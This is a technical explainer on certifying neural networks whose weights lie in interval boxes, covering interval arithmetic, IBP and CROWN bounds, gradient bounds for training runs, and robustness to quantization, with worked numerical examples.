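# Interval bounds on neural network weights: certifying perturbed, uncertain, updated and poisoned models

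## What does it mean to bound a network's weights?

A neural network computes its output from an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and its weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. Bounding the weights means replacing each fixed value with a range. For example, a weight of 1.2 might be replaced with the range from 1.1 to 1.3. Infinitely many networks have weights within these ranges, and the aim is to prove something about all of them.

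Bounds on a network's weights are needed whenever someone can limit how much the weights change but can't predict the exact change. A chip may store the weights with fewer digits, or radiation may flip a bit in memory. The owner may train the model further on new data, or an attacker may have slipped altered examples into the original training data. Tests on the original network don't show how the changed networks will behave, and nobody can test every possible changed network.

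### Networks and training steps

A *feed-forward ReLU network* passes its input through a sequence of layers. Layer k takes the vector zₖ₋₁ that the previous layer produced and computes

zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

Here z₀ is the input x, Wₖ is a matrix of weights, and bₖ is a vector of *biases*, constants that the layer adds to its weighted sums. ReLU ("rectified linear unit") keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one raw score per class, called a *logit*, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. θ stands for all the weights and biases together, and f(x, θ) for the output. From here on, "weights" includes the biases.

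Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) picks a small batch of training examples, averages their gradients, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

new θ = old θ − α × (average gradient over the batch)

where α is the learning rate. The smallest possible case is a single neuron y = wx, with no bias and no ReLU. Start it at w = 1 and train it on one example, x = 2 with target 3, using half the squared error as the loss. The slope is (wx − 3)x = (2 − 3) × 2 = −2. With α = 0.1 the step gives w = 1.2. This neuron will do for most of the ideas below.

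### Intervals and weight boxes

A closed interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b. Arithmetic on intervals works on their endpoints. Daumas, Lester and Muñoz (2007), in *Verified Real Number Calculations*, give the four standard rules, which they checked inside a theorem prover with aircraft software in mind:

| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] | [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7] |
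| Subtract | [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c] | [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [−4, −1] |
| Multiply | smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | [−1, 2] × [3, 5] = [−5, 10] |
| Divide | [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], only if [c, d] excludes 0 | [1, 2] ÷ [4, 5] = [0.2, 0.5] |

These rules are useful for proofs because they have the *inclusion property*: if you apply the ordinary operation to any number from the first interval and any number from the second, the result lies in the computed interval. The property still holds after a thousand chained operations, although the interval may by then be much wider than necessary.

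A *weight box* is the set of all weight vectors in which each weight lies in its own interval, independently of the others. With two weights, the box is a rectangle. With a million, it is the million-dimensional equivalent, and two lists of a million numbers, the lower and upper ends of the intervals, still describe it completely.

### Uncertain inputs and uncertain weights

Most work on proving properties of neural networks holds the weights fixed and lets the input vary. It is motivated by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make the network get them wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical requirement, that the logit of the true class stays at least as high as every other logit for every image whose pixels each differ from those of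 a given image x by less than ε. The paper uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes an interval for every unit of the network, layer by layer.

In a weight certificate, the input x is fixed instead, and the requirement must hold for every θ in a box. The input and the weights can also vary at once. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, do this for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. They take a box of inputs and a box of weights, and check that every pairing gives a safe output.

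Bounding the weights instead of the inputs can produce a much wider range of outputs, even when the intervals are the same. In a chain of twenty neurons that each multiply what they receive by a weight of 1, an input range of [0.9, 1.1] gives an output range of [0.9, 1.1]. If the input is fixed at 1 and each *weight* ranges over [0.9, 1.1], the output can be anything from 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, to 1.1²⁰, about 6.7. Networks with weights within these intervals reach both extremes, so the spread is not caused by imprecise arithmetic. There are also far more weights than inputs. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, holds 3,072 numbers, while the smallest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on it has about 471,000 parameters.

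*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) makes precise the difference between uncertain inputs and uncertain weights. Uncertain inputs enter the calculation linearly because they are multiplied by fixed weights. Uncertain weights multiply activations that are also uncertain, so the problem involves polynomials. In networks with no activation function, where each unit passes on its weighted sum, every verification problem that earlier work had classified takes polynomial time if the weights are fixed. If the weights can vary, even within very narrow intervals, verification becomes ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. These are worst-case results, and many particular networks may be easy to verify, but they make it unsurprising that practical methods mostly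 compute approximate bounds.

### What counts as a proof

For the earlier neuron y = wx, with x = 2 and w somewhere in [1.1, 1.3], the output lies in [2.2, 2.6]. Interval arithmetic gives exactly that range for this tiny network.

A method is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property. Suppose a cruder method rounds its answer outwards to whole numbers and reports [2, 3]. This interval contains every true output, so the method is sound, and it proves that y is at least 2. But it is incomplete, because y is also always at least 2.1 and the method cannot prove that. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, reserve the word "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and use "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. Almost all work on weight boxes is certification in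 this sense.

Sampling is not a sound way to bound the output, because it can miss the worst case. The smallest output from a thousand sampled values of w might be 2.203, but w = 1.1 gives 2.2. That gap is small, but a missed case can also change a network's classification. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" that survived a strong automated attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found an equally small alteration that made the same network classify it as a "two".

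A *certificate* is a proved statement that holds for every network, or every dataset, in a stated set, such as "for all w in [1.1, 1.3], y is at least 2". A *vacuous bound* is sound but too wide to exclude any outcome of interest. For example, an interval of [−1000, 1000] for the neuron would be correct but useless. For classifiers, a natural baseline is a classifier that always gives the same answer, since no alteration to the input can change its output. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, Gowal and colleagues obtained a verified error rate of 93.87% against tiny changes to the pixels, meaning that they could guarantee a correct answer on only about 6% of images. This bound is weak but not vacuous, because the baseline's verified error is 99.9%.

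### Three problems

Work on weight boxes divides by what is given and what is sought.

The most direct task is *bounding the outputs*. Given a box and an input x, the method must find numbers L and U such that L ≤ f(x, θ) ≤ U for every θ in the box. An engineer moving a network to a low-precision chip can use these bounds to show that rounding cannot change a prediction. For a classifier, the useful quantity to bound is the *margin*, the predicted class's logit minus the largest other logit, because the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how much the margin can change when each weight in a layer may shift by up to ε.

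*Finding a safe box* starts with a requirement, such as keeping 90% accuracy on the model's existing task, and looks for a region of weights in which every model meets it. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) call a connected region of this kind around the current model a *locally invariant domain* (LID). They look for a large one, because a region containing only the current model would qualify if that model meets the requirement, but would permit no change. For the neuron, if y must stay between 2 and 3 at x = 2, the safe interval for w is [1, 1.5]. If a later update proposes w = 1.7, the owner can set w to 1.5 instead without testing the model again. This is useful in continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without losing old ones. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) keeps a centre and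 a radius for each weight and trains the next task inside the resulting intervals.

*Bounding a training run* means computing a box that contains every weight vector a given training procedure could return on any of a set of possible datasets. These weight vectors are the *reachable weights*. If an attacker could have moved the target in the neuron's single training step from 3 to anything in [2.5, 3.5], the error wx − target lies in [−1.5, −0.5], the slope in [−3, −1], and the new weight in [1.1, 1.3]. The box used above is therefore the set of all weights this attacker could have produced. A company that trains on data from the open web could use such a box to show that no attacker within a stated limit could have flipped a particular prediction.

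Working with weights helps here because there are too many possible datasets to check individually, with more than 10⁴¹ ways to delete just ten examples from a set of 60,000. Sosnin and colleagues instead search a single box of weights. If the box contains every reachable model, the worst model in the box is at least as bad as the worst model that any allowed dataset could produce. The box has to be propagated through every training step, and it tends to grow along the way.

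Of the three tasks, finding a safe box and bounding a training run both rely on the third, bounding outputs. A search for a safe box has to bound the outputs of each candidate, and after bounding a training run, we still have to bound the outputs of the final box to learn anything about predictions. A cautious method makes a safe box too small, because the box must exclude every bad model, and makes a reachable box too large, because that box must include every reachable model. If the reachable box fits inside the safe one, as [1.1, 1.3] fits inside [1, 1.5], then every reachable model is safe.

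The field began with proofs about trained networks with fixed weights. It then moved to intervals over weights, and later to intervals over gradients, which made it possible to bound training itself (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026). Their paper, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, uses bounds on training to put an upper limit on the expected gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.

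### What a box leaves out

A box cannot record that two weights move together. Suppose a neuron has two weights, both starting at 1, and its two inputs are equal in every training example. The weights then receive identical gradients at every step, so they stay equal. If each can end anywhere in [1.1, 1.3], the reachable pairs form the diagonal of a square, but the box is the whole square. It therefore allows w₁ − w₂ to range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the difference is always 0 on the diagonal. The bound is still sound because the square contains the diagonal. But a certificate may fail because of a corner of the square that no training run could reach, so a failed certificate does not show that there is a real fault.

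Sosnin and colleagues also consider polytopes, which are regions with flat sides at any angle. A polytope can fit a diagonal set of weights more closely than a box can, but using one requires solving a set of optimisation problems at each training step. Boxes remain popular because they need little computation. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, pushing a weight box through a network takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run.

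A box also contains no information about probability. Its centre and its farthest corner count equally, even if the corner is very unlikely. Any probability distribution over the weights has to be used separately. Wicker and colleagues, for example, first prove that a box is safe and then calculate how much of the distribution falls inside it. That probability can be low even when each weight is very likely to be within its interval. If each of 100 independent weights has a 99% chance of falling within its interval, the chance that they all do is only about 37%.

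## How do intervals pass through a network whose weights are uncertain?

If a network's weights lie in a box, its activations become intervals because they depend on the weights of earlier layers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) must therefore multiply intervals by intervals in every layer after the first. The other two steps, adding the biases and applying the ReLU, are simple. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the exact output interval. For example, [−0.1, 1.1] becomes [0, 1.1].

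### Multiplying intervals by intervals

A unit in a network adds up many products, one for each activation zⱼ that it receives with weight wⱼ. With the multiplication rule from the previous section, which takes the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products, its interval is

lower end = sum over j of the smallest endpoint product of wⱼ and zⱼ

upper end = sum over j of the largest endpoint product of wⱼ and zⱼ

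This *endpoint rule* gives the exact range of the weighted sum if the intervals vary independently, but it is slow in practice. Nguyen (2010), in *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*, counts eight floating-point multiplications for each pair of intervals, because a computer has to round each of the four endpoint products once down and once up. The rule also has to pick out minima and maxima, so it can't use the highly optimised libraries that multiply ordinary matrices.

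Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, gets round this by writing each interval as a midpoint and a radius. Let A have midpoint Ac and radius Ar, and let B have midpoint Bc and radius Br. Any number in A is Ac + a, where a is at most Ar in size, and any number in B is Bc + b, where b is at most Br in size. Multiplying out gives

(Ac + a)(Bc + b) = AcBc + Ac·b + a·Bc + a·b

so the product can't be farther from AcBc than the largest possible sizes of the last three terms added together. The rule is therefore

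midpoint = AcBc

radius = |Ac|Br + Ar(|Bc| + Br)

The same formulas work for whole matrices, with absolute values taken entry by entry. They need one ordinary matrix product for the midpoint and two for the radius. To account for rounding, the computer calculates the midpoint twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, which adds a fourth product. This is why passing a box through a network takes four times as much computation as an ordinary pass.

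Rump's rule sometimes gives an interval that is too wide. In Nguyen's example, the exact product of [0, 2] and [0, 4] is [0, 8]. The midpoints and the radii are both 1 and 2, so Rump's rule gives 2 ± 6, or [−4, 8]. This is 1.5 times as wide as the exact interval, and Rump proved that this ratio is the worst possible, for matrices as well as for single products. The excess is small for narrow intervals. If the radii are at most fractions e and f of the absolute values of the midpoints, the computed radius is at most 1 + ef/(e + f) times the true one. When both fractions are 10%, that factor is 1.05. The excess did not build up in Rump's tests on longer calculations, but he warns against using the method when a calculation combines many very wide intervals.

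A ReLU network can often avoid this loss. Nguyen shows that four ordinary matrix products give the exact endpoints when one of the two matrices has no negative entries. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this applies to every layer after the first. The largest possible sum uses the upper end of each weight, multiplied by the upper end of the activation if that weight value is positive and by the lower end if it is negative. When both matrices may have negative entries, Nguyen's nine-product method gives intervals at most 1.18 times as wide as the exact ones.

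### A worked example

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The input is (1, −1), the hidden weights are [[1, 0.5], [0.5, −1]] and the output weights are (1, −1). The hidden units output 0.5 and 1.5, so the network outputs −1. The sign of this output determines a decision, and each of the six weights may change by up to 0.1.

- Hidden unit 1: [0.9, 1.1] × 1 + [0.4, 0.6] × (−1) = [0.3, 0.7]
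- Hidden unit 2: [0.4, 0.6] × 1 + [−1.1, −0.9] × (−1) = [1.3, 1.7]
- Output: [0.9, 1.1] × [0.3, 0.7] + [−1.1, −0.9] × [1.3, 1.7] = [0.27, 0.77] + [−1.87, −1.17] = [−1.60, −0.40]

Both hidden intervals are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is negative for every network in the box, so its sign is certified.

If each weight may move by up to 0.2, the hidden intervals widen to [0.1, 0.9] and [1.1, 1.9], and the output interval widens to [−2.20, 0.20]. The sign is no longer certified, and it can actually change, because the network in the box with hidden weights [[1.2, 0.3], [0.3, −0.8]] and output weights (1.2, −0.8) outputs 0.20. For a movement of up to r, the upper end of the output interval is 6r − 1, provided r is at most 0.25 so that neither hidden unit can go negative. The certificate therefore holds for every r below 1/6.

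With Rump's rule in the output layer, the interval at a movement of 0.1 is −1 ± 0.64, or [−1.64, −0.36]. This still certifies the sign, but certification fails at a movement of about 0.151 instead of 0.167.

### When the bounds are exact

The endpoint rule gave the exact range here because each uncertain weight occurs only once in the formula for the output:

y = v₁ ReLU(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂) + v₂ ReLU(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

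Whenever this formula adds or multiplies two quantities, they depend on different weights. Pushing one to its highest value doesn't restrict the other, so each combination of endpoints that the calculation uses is attained by some network in the box. The argument holds for any network with one hidden layer, a fixed input and a single output.

If a quantity occurs more than once, interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as though it could vary separately. This is the *dependency problem*. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1]. Bounding the two expressions separately and adding the results gives [−5, 9]. But x and y cancel in the sum, which equals 2 + z, so the true range is [1, 3].

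The same problem can arise in a network once it has a third layer of weights, because a unit in the first hidden layer usually feeds several units in the next. Suppose a unit with value h feeds two units that both copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but if h lies in [0.9, 1.1], IBP gives both copies that interval and computes an output interval of [−0.2, 0.2]. Without this sharing, depth does not loosen the bounds. In a chain with one neuron per layer, such as the chain of twenty in the previous section, each weight occurs only once, so the bounds are exact.

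Differences of logits have the same problem even with one hidden layer, since all the logits use the same hidden units. Suppose the example network has two output logits, A with output weights (1, 1) and B with output weights (1, 0.5), and every weight can move by 0.1 as before. A then lies in [1.44, 2.64] and B in [0.79, 1.79]. These intervals overlap, so comparing them can't prove that A is always higher. If we subtract the output weights before multiplying by the hidden units, we get a single row of weights with intervals [−0.2, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.7]. The margin A − B then lies in [0.25, 1.33], which proves that A is always higher. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, describe the simpler test, in which the lower bound on the winning logit must be at least as high as the upper bound on every other logit. That test is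 sound, but it can't certify A in this example.

Interval bounds also stop being exact when the input is uncertain, because each input number feeds every hidden unit. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives a small example with fixed weights and two inputs that each range over [−1, 1]. The wrong class's logit minus the right class's is at most −0.3 throughout that region, so the prediction is always correct. IBP's upper bound on this difference is 0.6, which is above zero, so IBP cannot certify the prediction.

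Bounds that are exact for each input separately can still be loose for a whole dataset. Take a single neuron y = wx with w in [−0.1, 0.1] and require y to be at least 0 for two inputs, x = 1 and x = −1. For each input, some w breaks the requirement, so neither can be certified and the certified accuracy is 0%. But no single w breaks it for both inputs, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%. Sosnin and colleagues accept this looseness and bound the worst case for each test input separately, then average the results. This is sound because the average of the separate worst cases is at least as bad as the average result for any single choice of weights.

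### How the looseness grows with width and depth

Mao and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio that they call *tightness*: the width of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. They analyse networks with fixed weights, no activation functions and inputs that may each move by ε. With weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the two radii are

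smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. The only difference is when the absolute values are taken. In the smallest box, a positive path from an input to an output can cancel a negative path between the same two units. IBP discards the signs at every layer, so the paths only add up.

In a two-layer network of this sort, IBP is exact only if all the paths between each input and each output have the same sign. Random weights rarely meet this condition. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, as is typical before training, Mao and colleagues show that the ratio of the average exact width to the average IBP width shrinks like one over the square root of the number of hidden units. At 500 units it is about 0.056. The ratio also falls exponentially with depth. With four layers of weights and at least 500 units in each hidden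 layer, it is at most 0.056², or about 0.003, so IBP's intervals are on average over 300 times too wide. They measured the same trends in untrained ReLU networks.

Krukowski and colleagues reach a similar result for layers that only rotate or reflect their input. A rotated box no longer lines up with the axes, so IBP encloses it in a larger box, which the next layer then rotates. With n units per layer, each layer multiplies the width by about √(2n/π), which is roughly 8 when n is 100. After five layers, the computed box is about 8⁵, or 33,000, times as wide as the original, while the smallest correct box is only about 8 times as wide for any number of layers.

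Both results assume fixed weights, so neither is a theorem about weight boxes. They are still relevant because uncertainty in the first layer's weights produces intervals on its activations, which pass through the later layers much as an uncertain input would. Uncertainty in the later weights adds to the width. Some of the output interval's width is real, as it was in the chain of twenty neurons, and some comes from the method, but you can't tell from the width alone how much of each there is.

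Training can make a network easier to bound. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. The version trained on the most damaging altered images an attack could find had a tightness of 0.001 and an ordinary accuracy of 81.2%. The version trained to keep its own IBP bounds small had a tightness of 0.803, but its accuracy was much lower, at 63.0%. Methods that apply IBP less strictly fell in between.

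The alternative is to track the dependencies. In *affine arithmetic*, which Krukowski and colleagues recommend, each quantity is a linear expression in a set of shared variables, so terms can cancel before the calculation turns the expression into an interval at the end. For a ReLU that might be on or off, they substitute a linear approximation and add a new variable to cover its error. Affine arithmetic is exact for linear layers with fixed weights. With uncertain weights, however, each layer multiplies two uncertain expressions, and the resulting quadratic terms need their own error terms. Some work on memory faults instead tracks dependencies with star sets, which also keep linear relations between units.

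### Bounding the gradients

To bound a training run, we need intervals for the gradients as well as the outputs. Ordinary training computes gradients by *back-propagation*. It starts with the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output and works backwards, so that each layer turns the slopes at its own output into slopes for its weights, its biases and its inputs. Write gₖ for the gradient of the loss with respect to layer k's weighted sums before the ReLU. Then

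gradient for the weights Wₖ = gₖ zₖ₋₁ᵀ

gradient for the biases bₖ = gₖ

gradient for the layer's inputs zₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀ gₖ

and multiplying this last gradient by the slope of the previous layer's ReLU gives gₖ₋₁. (The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues replace every quantity in these equations with an interval and every operation with its interval version. The forward pass supplies the intervals for the activations.

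The starting interval depends on the loss. The squared error (ŷ − y)² has slope 2(ŷ − y), so if the output ŷ lies in [L, U] and the label y is fixed, the slope lies in [2(L − y), 2(U − y)]. If the label may also vary, interval subtraction gives the bounds. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has slope p − y, where p is the vector of class probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The probability of class i is one divided by the sum, over all classes j, of exp(zⱼ − zᵢ), where zⱼ is the logit of class j. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) get a lower bound on this probability by setting zᵢ to its lowest value and every zⱼ to its highest. As printed, the sum includes the term for class i itself, which is always exp(0) = 1, but the bound uses both the highest and lowest values of zᵢ in that term, an instance of the dependency problem. They report that interval bounds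 for cross-entropy with several classes are particularly loose, and that their guarantees are weaker there than for regression or two-class problems.

ReLU has slope 0 for a negative input and 1 for a positive one. If the interval for a unit's weighted sum spans zero, the slope's interval is [0, 1], since the gradient might pass through the unit in full or not at all.

Take the two-layer example again, with weights that may move by 0.1, a target of 0 and half the squared error as the loss. The slope at the output then equals the output, [−1.60, −0.40]. The gradient for the first output weight, v₁, is this slope times hidden unit 1:

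[−1.60, −0.40] × [0.3, 0.7] = [−1.12, −0.12]

Backpropagating through v₁ gives a gradient at hidden unit 1 of [0.9, 1.1] × [−1.60, −0.40] = [−1.76, −0.36]. The unit is certainly on and its first input is 1, so the hidden weight w₁₁ has the same gradient interval. The whole interval is negative, so the next step of gradient descent on this example will increase w₁₁ for every network in the box.

These intervals are not exact, although the output interval was. The gradient for v₁ is (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)h₁, where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden units, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of h₁ as if they could vary independently. The gradient's true range is about [−0.87, −0.25], about three-fifths as wide as the computed interval. So back-propagation loosens the bounds even in a network small enough for an exact forward pass, and a method that bounds training has to carry that looseness into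 the next step.

Gradients with respect to the input are useful for explaining which features influenced a prediction, and they are looser still, because each input gathers contributions from every hidden unit. For the first input here, the calculation gives

[0.9, 1.1] × [−1.76, −0.36] + [0.4, 0.6] × [0.36, 1.76] ≈ [−1.79, 0.73]

In the original network this gradient is −0.5. With the weights free to move by 0.1, the interval doesn't even settle its sign.

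### CROWN with interval weights

CROWN works backward from the output, in the opposite direction to IBP. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, then replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above or below it. It substitutes the weighted sums from the layer before and repeats until the bound depends only on the input. For example, if a unit's weighted sum z lies in [−1, 3], the line 0.75(z + 1) is never below the ReLU on that range, and the line z is never above it. To get an upper bound on the output, CROWN uses the upper line for a unit whose coefficient is positive and the lower line for one whose coefficient is negative.

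With fixed weights, this lets opposite paths cancel before anything becomes an interval. In the network that subtracts two copies of h, the coefficient of h is 1 − 1 = 0, so CROWN finds that the output is exactly 0, whereas IBP gave [−0.2, 0.2].

The 2024 paper by Sosnin and colleagues extends CROWN to interval weights. The coefficients become intervals, and interval matrix products combine them. A coefficient's interval can span zero, as it does for any output weight whose magnitude is smaller than its radius. Bounding the unit then requires its upper line for some networks in the box and its lower line for others, so neither line is safe for all of them. The method instead replaces the line with a precomputed numerical bound on the unit's value. The result is still sound, but it no longer expresses the unit in terms of earlier layers, so the unit's uncertainty can't cancel with that of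 other units.

The copying network shows how much advantage remains. Let its input be 1, let h = w × 1, and let all five weights (w, the two that make the copies, and the two that subtract them) move by 0.1. The coefficient of h is then

[0.9, 1.1] × [0.9, 1.1] + [−1.1, −0.9] × [0.9, 1.1] = [−0.4, 0.4]

This spans zero, so CROWN uses the numerical bound on h, which is 1.1, and gets [−0.44, 0.44]. IBP gives about [−0.60, 0.60]. CROWN's interval happens to be exact here, and CROWN has kept some of the cancellation.

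For other networks, CROWN gives the wider interval. Unlike an ordinary matrix product, a product of interval matrices can depend on which pair is multiplied first, and IBP starts at the input while CROWN starts at the output. In the two-layer example, CROWN first combines the output weights with the hidden weights, which gives coefficients of [0.15, 0.85] and [1.17, 1.87] for the two inputs. Multiplying by the input (1, −1) then gives an output of [−1.72, −0.32]. This interval is wider because each output weight enters the calculation twice, once for each input, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. Both hidden units are certainly on, so approximating the ReLUs adds no width.

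| Method, on the two-layer example | Output when weights move by 0.1 | Sign certified for movements up to about |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, endpoint rule | [−1.60, −0.40] | 0.167 |
| IBP, midpoint-radius rule in the output layer | [−1.64, −0.36] | 0.151 |
| CROWN, endpoint rule | [−1.72, −0.32] | 0.149 |

Sosnin and colleagues used each method to bound whole training runs of networks that predict household electricity consumption. They varied the networks' width and depth and measured the average width of the final weight intervals. CROWN gave narrower intervals for deeper networks, while IBP sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones. The examples above suggest a reason: with one hidden layer, one output and a known input, IBP's forward pass is already exact, so CROWN can at best equal it, but with more layers IBP counts shared units repeatedly and misses cancellation. However, the experiment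 doesn't isolate the forward pass, because small differences in the bounds affect every later training step.

IBP and CROWN are both sound, so the true output lies in both intervals. Sosnin and colleagues therefore keep the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds, which gives an interval at least as tight as either method's alone. The drawback is that CROWN takes much more computation. For a network with m layers of n units, computation per example grows in proportion to mn² for IBP and m²n³ for CROWN. Ignoring constant factors, CROWN takes about 300 times as much computation as IBP for three layers of 100 units.

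CROWN can in principle handle the backward pass too, as part of one long calculation. But its straight-line bounds on the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues got their tightest bounds by using IBP and CROWN together on the forward pass and IBP alone on the backward pass.

### Software and rounding errors

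Few people need to program these rules by hand. The open-source library auto_LiRPA derives CROWN-style bounds automatically from a network's computation graph and accepts intervals on weights as well as inputs. Sosnin and colleagues have also published their code for bounding training runs.

Computers store a limited number of digits, and careless rounding can make a sound method unsound. Rump gives the example of a machine that keeps two decimal digits. The exact product of [1.2, 1.4] and [9.1, 9.3] is [10.92, 13.02]. Rounding each end to the nearest two-digit number would give [11, 13], which leaves out possible values at both ends. To be safe, the endpoint rule must round the lower end down and the upper end up, which gives [10, 14]. Rump's midpoint-radius rule adds an allowance for rounding to the radius and gives 12 ± 1.7, or [10.3, 13.7]. This is narrower than [10, 14], even though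 the midpoint-radius rule can never be tighter than the endpoint rule in exact arithmetic.

Processors that follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, can round up or down on request. Rump's 1999 method changes the rounding direction only between whole matrix products, so it can use fast libraries to compute them. *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* (Rump, 2011) gives methods that rarely need to change the direction, some of which rely on advance estimates of the rounding error. Fast methods of this kind can depend on an assumption about the order of operations, which may not hold when a program runs on several cores.

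Krukowski and colleagues moved their calculations from Python to a C++ interval library to control rounding, and believed they were the first to deal with rounding errors in this setting. That is doubtful, since Sosnin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Singh and others that already used linear bounds with interval weights to account for floating-point error.

Rounding matters little in the two-layer example, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a relative error of less than one part in a million per operation and the output stays 0.40 away from zero. It matters more when the margin is tiny or when errors can build up over a long calculation. The deployed network also rounds whenever it runs, and a proof in exact arithmetic covers this only if the intervals are wide enough to include the effect.

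## Does a network survive rounding and memory faults in its weights?

Chips in phones, cars and aircraft often store a network's weights with fewer digits than the computer that trained it. This rounding, called *quantization*, changes almost every weight slightly, while a fault in the chip's memory may change only one weight but by a large amount. A certificate for rounding can cover changes to every weight at once because the intervals are narrow. The intervals for memory faults are so wide that a certificate can hold only for a limited number of faulty weights.

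We can also deal with rounding without a weight box. If the quantized network already exists, we know its weights exactly and can compare it directly with the original.

### How far every weight can move

The *certified weight radius* of a network at a given input is the largest r for which a method can prove that the prediction stays the same whenever every weight moves by less than r. In the two-layer example from the previous section, IBP certified the sign of the output for movements below 1/6, so the certified radius is 1/6. CROWN gave a slightly smaller radius. Some papers perturb only one layer or one row of a weight matrix, so radii from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same weights.

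Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of a step s moves it by at most s/2. If s/2 is below the certified radius, rounding can't change the prediction. A common scheme for storing weights in Q bits sets the step separately for each layer:

s = (largest absolute weight in the layer) / (2^(Q−1) − 1)

The largest weight in each layer of the example is 1. Rounding to 8 bits uses a step of 1/127, so no weight moves by more than about 0.004. With 4 bits, no weight moves by more than about 0.071. Both limits are below 1/6, so the rounding cannot change the sign. With 3 bits the step is 1/3 and the limit is exactly 1/6, so the certificate just fails.

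Rounding to 3 bits does not in fact break the network. Its weights of 1 and −1 are already multiples of 1/3, so rounding doesn't change them. The two weights of 0.5 lie halfway between 1/3 and 2/3. The output is −4/3 if both round up and −2/3 if both round down. The certificate failed because it also had to cover networks that this rounding scheme would never produce.

A certified radius is more useful before the quantized weights exist, for example when a designer is deciding how many bits to use, than afterwards, when running the finished network on a single known input gives the answer for that input. It also helps with analogue chips, whose weights vary from device to device, so nobody knows exactly which network a given chip will run. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work in which minor variations between devices caused large worst-case drops in performance.

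Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, developed an efficient way to compute such a radius. According to Zubair and colleagues, the method bounds the network's output with linear functions, much as CROWN does, and can give each row of a weight matrix its own radius. Weng's team also used these bounds when quantizing networks, which gave better accuracy than quantizing without them.

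Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the change in the margin instead. Suppose that each weight in one hidden layer can move by up to ε. Each unit in that layer then moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. To follow this movement to the output, the bound multiplies it by one number for each later layer:

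change in margin ≤ ε × ‖z‖₁ × R × ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖₁

Here z is the input to the layer whose weights change, vᵢ and vⱼ are the output weights of the two classes, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. R is the product of the largest ‖·‖₁ of any unit's weights in each hidden layer between that layer and the output. Dividing the original margin by the product of the factors after ε gives a certified radius.

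In the earlier two-class version of the example, the output weights are (1, 1) for class A and (1, 0.5) for class B, and A leads by 0.75. The absolute values of the inputs add up to 2, and the two sets of output weights differ by 0.5. No other hidden layer lies between the hidden weights and the output weights, so changing each hidden weight by at most ε changes the margin by at most ε × 2 × 0.5 = ε. The certified radius for the hidden weights is therefore 0.75, which is exact.

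In deeper networks this *norm product* can be very loose, because it treats every unit in a layer as if it were the most sensitive. Suppose that in a layer of 100 units, the absolute values of the incoming weights sum to 10 for one unit and to 1 for each of the others. The norm product allows all 100 units to move ten times as far as the units that feed them. IBP bounds each unit's movement using that unit's own weights. When only one layer's weights change and the input is known, IBP is therefore never looser than the norm product, if it subtracts the two classes' output weights before multiplying.

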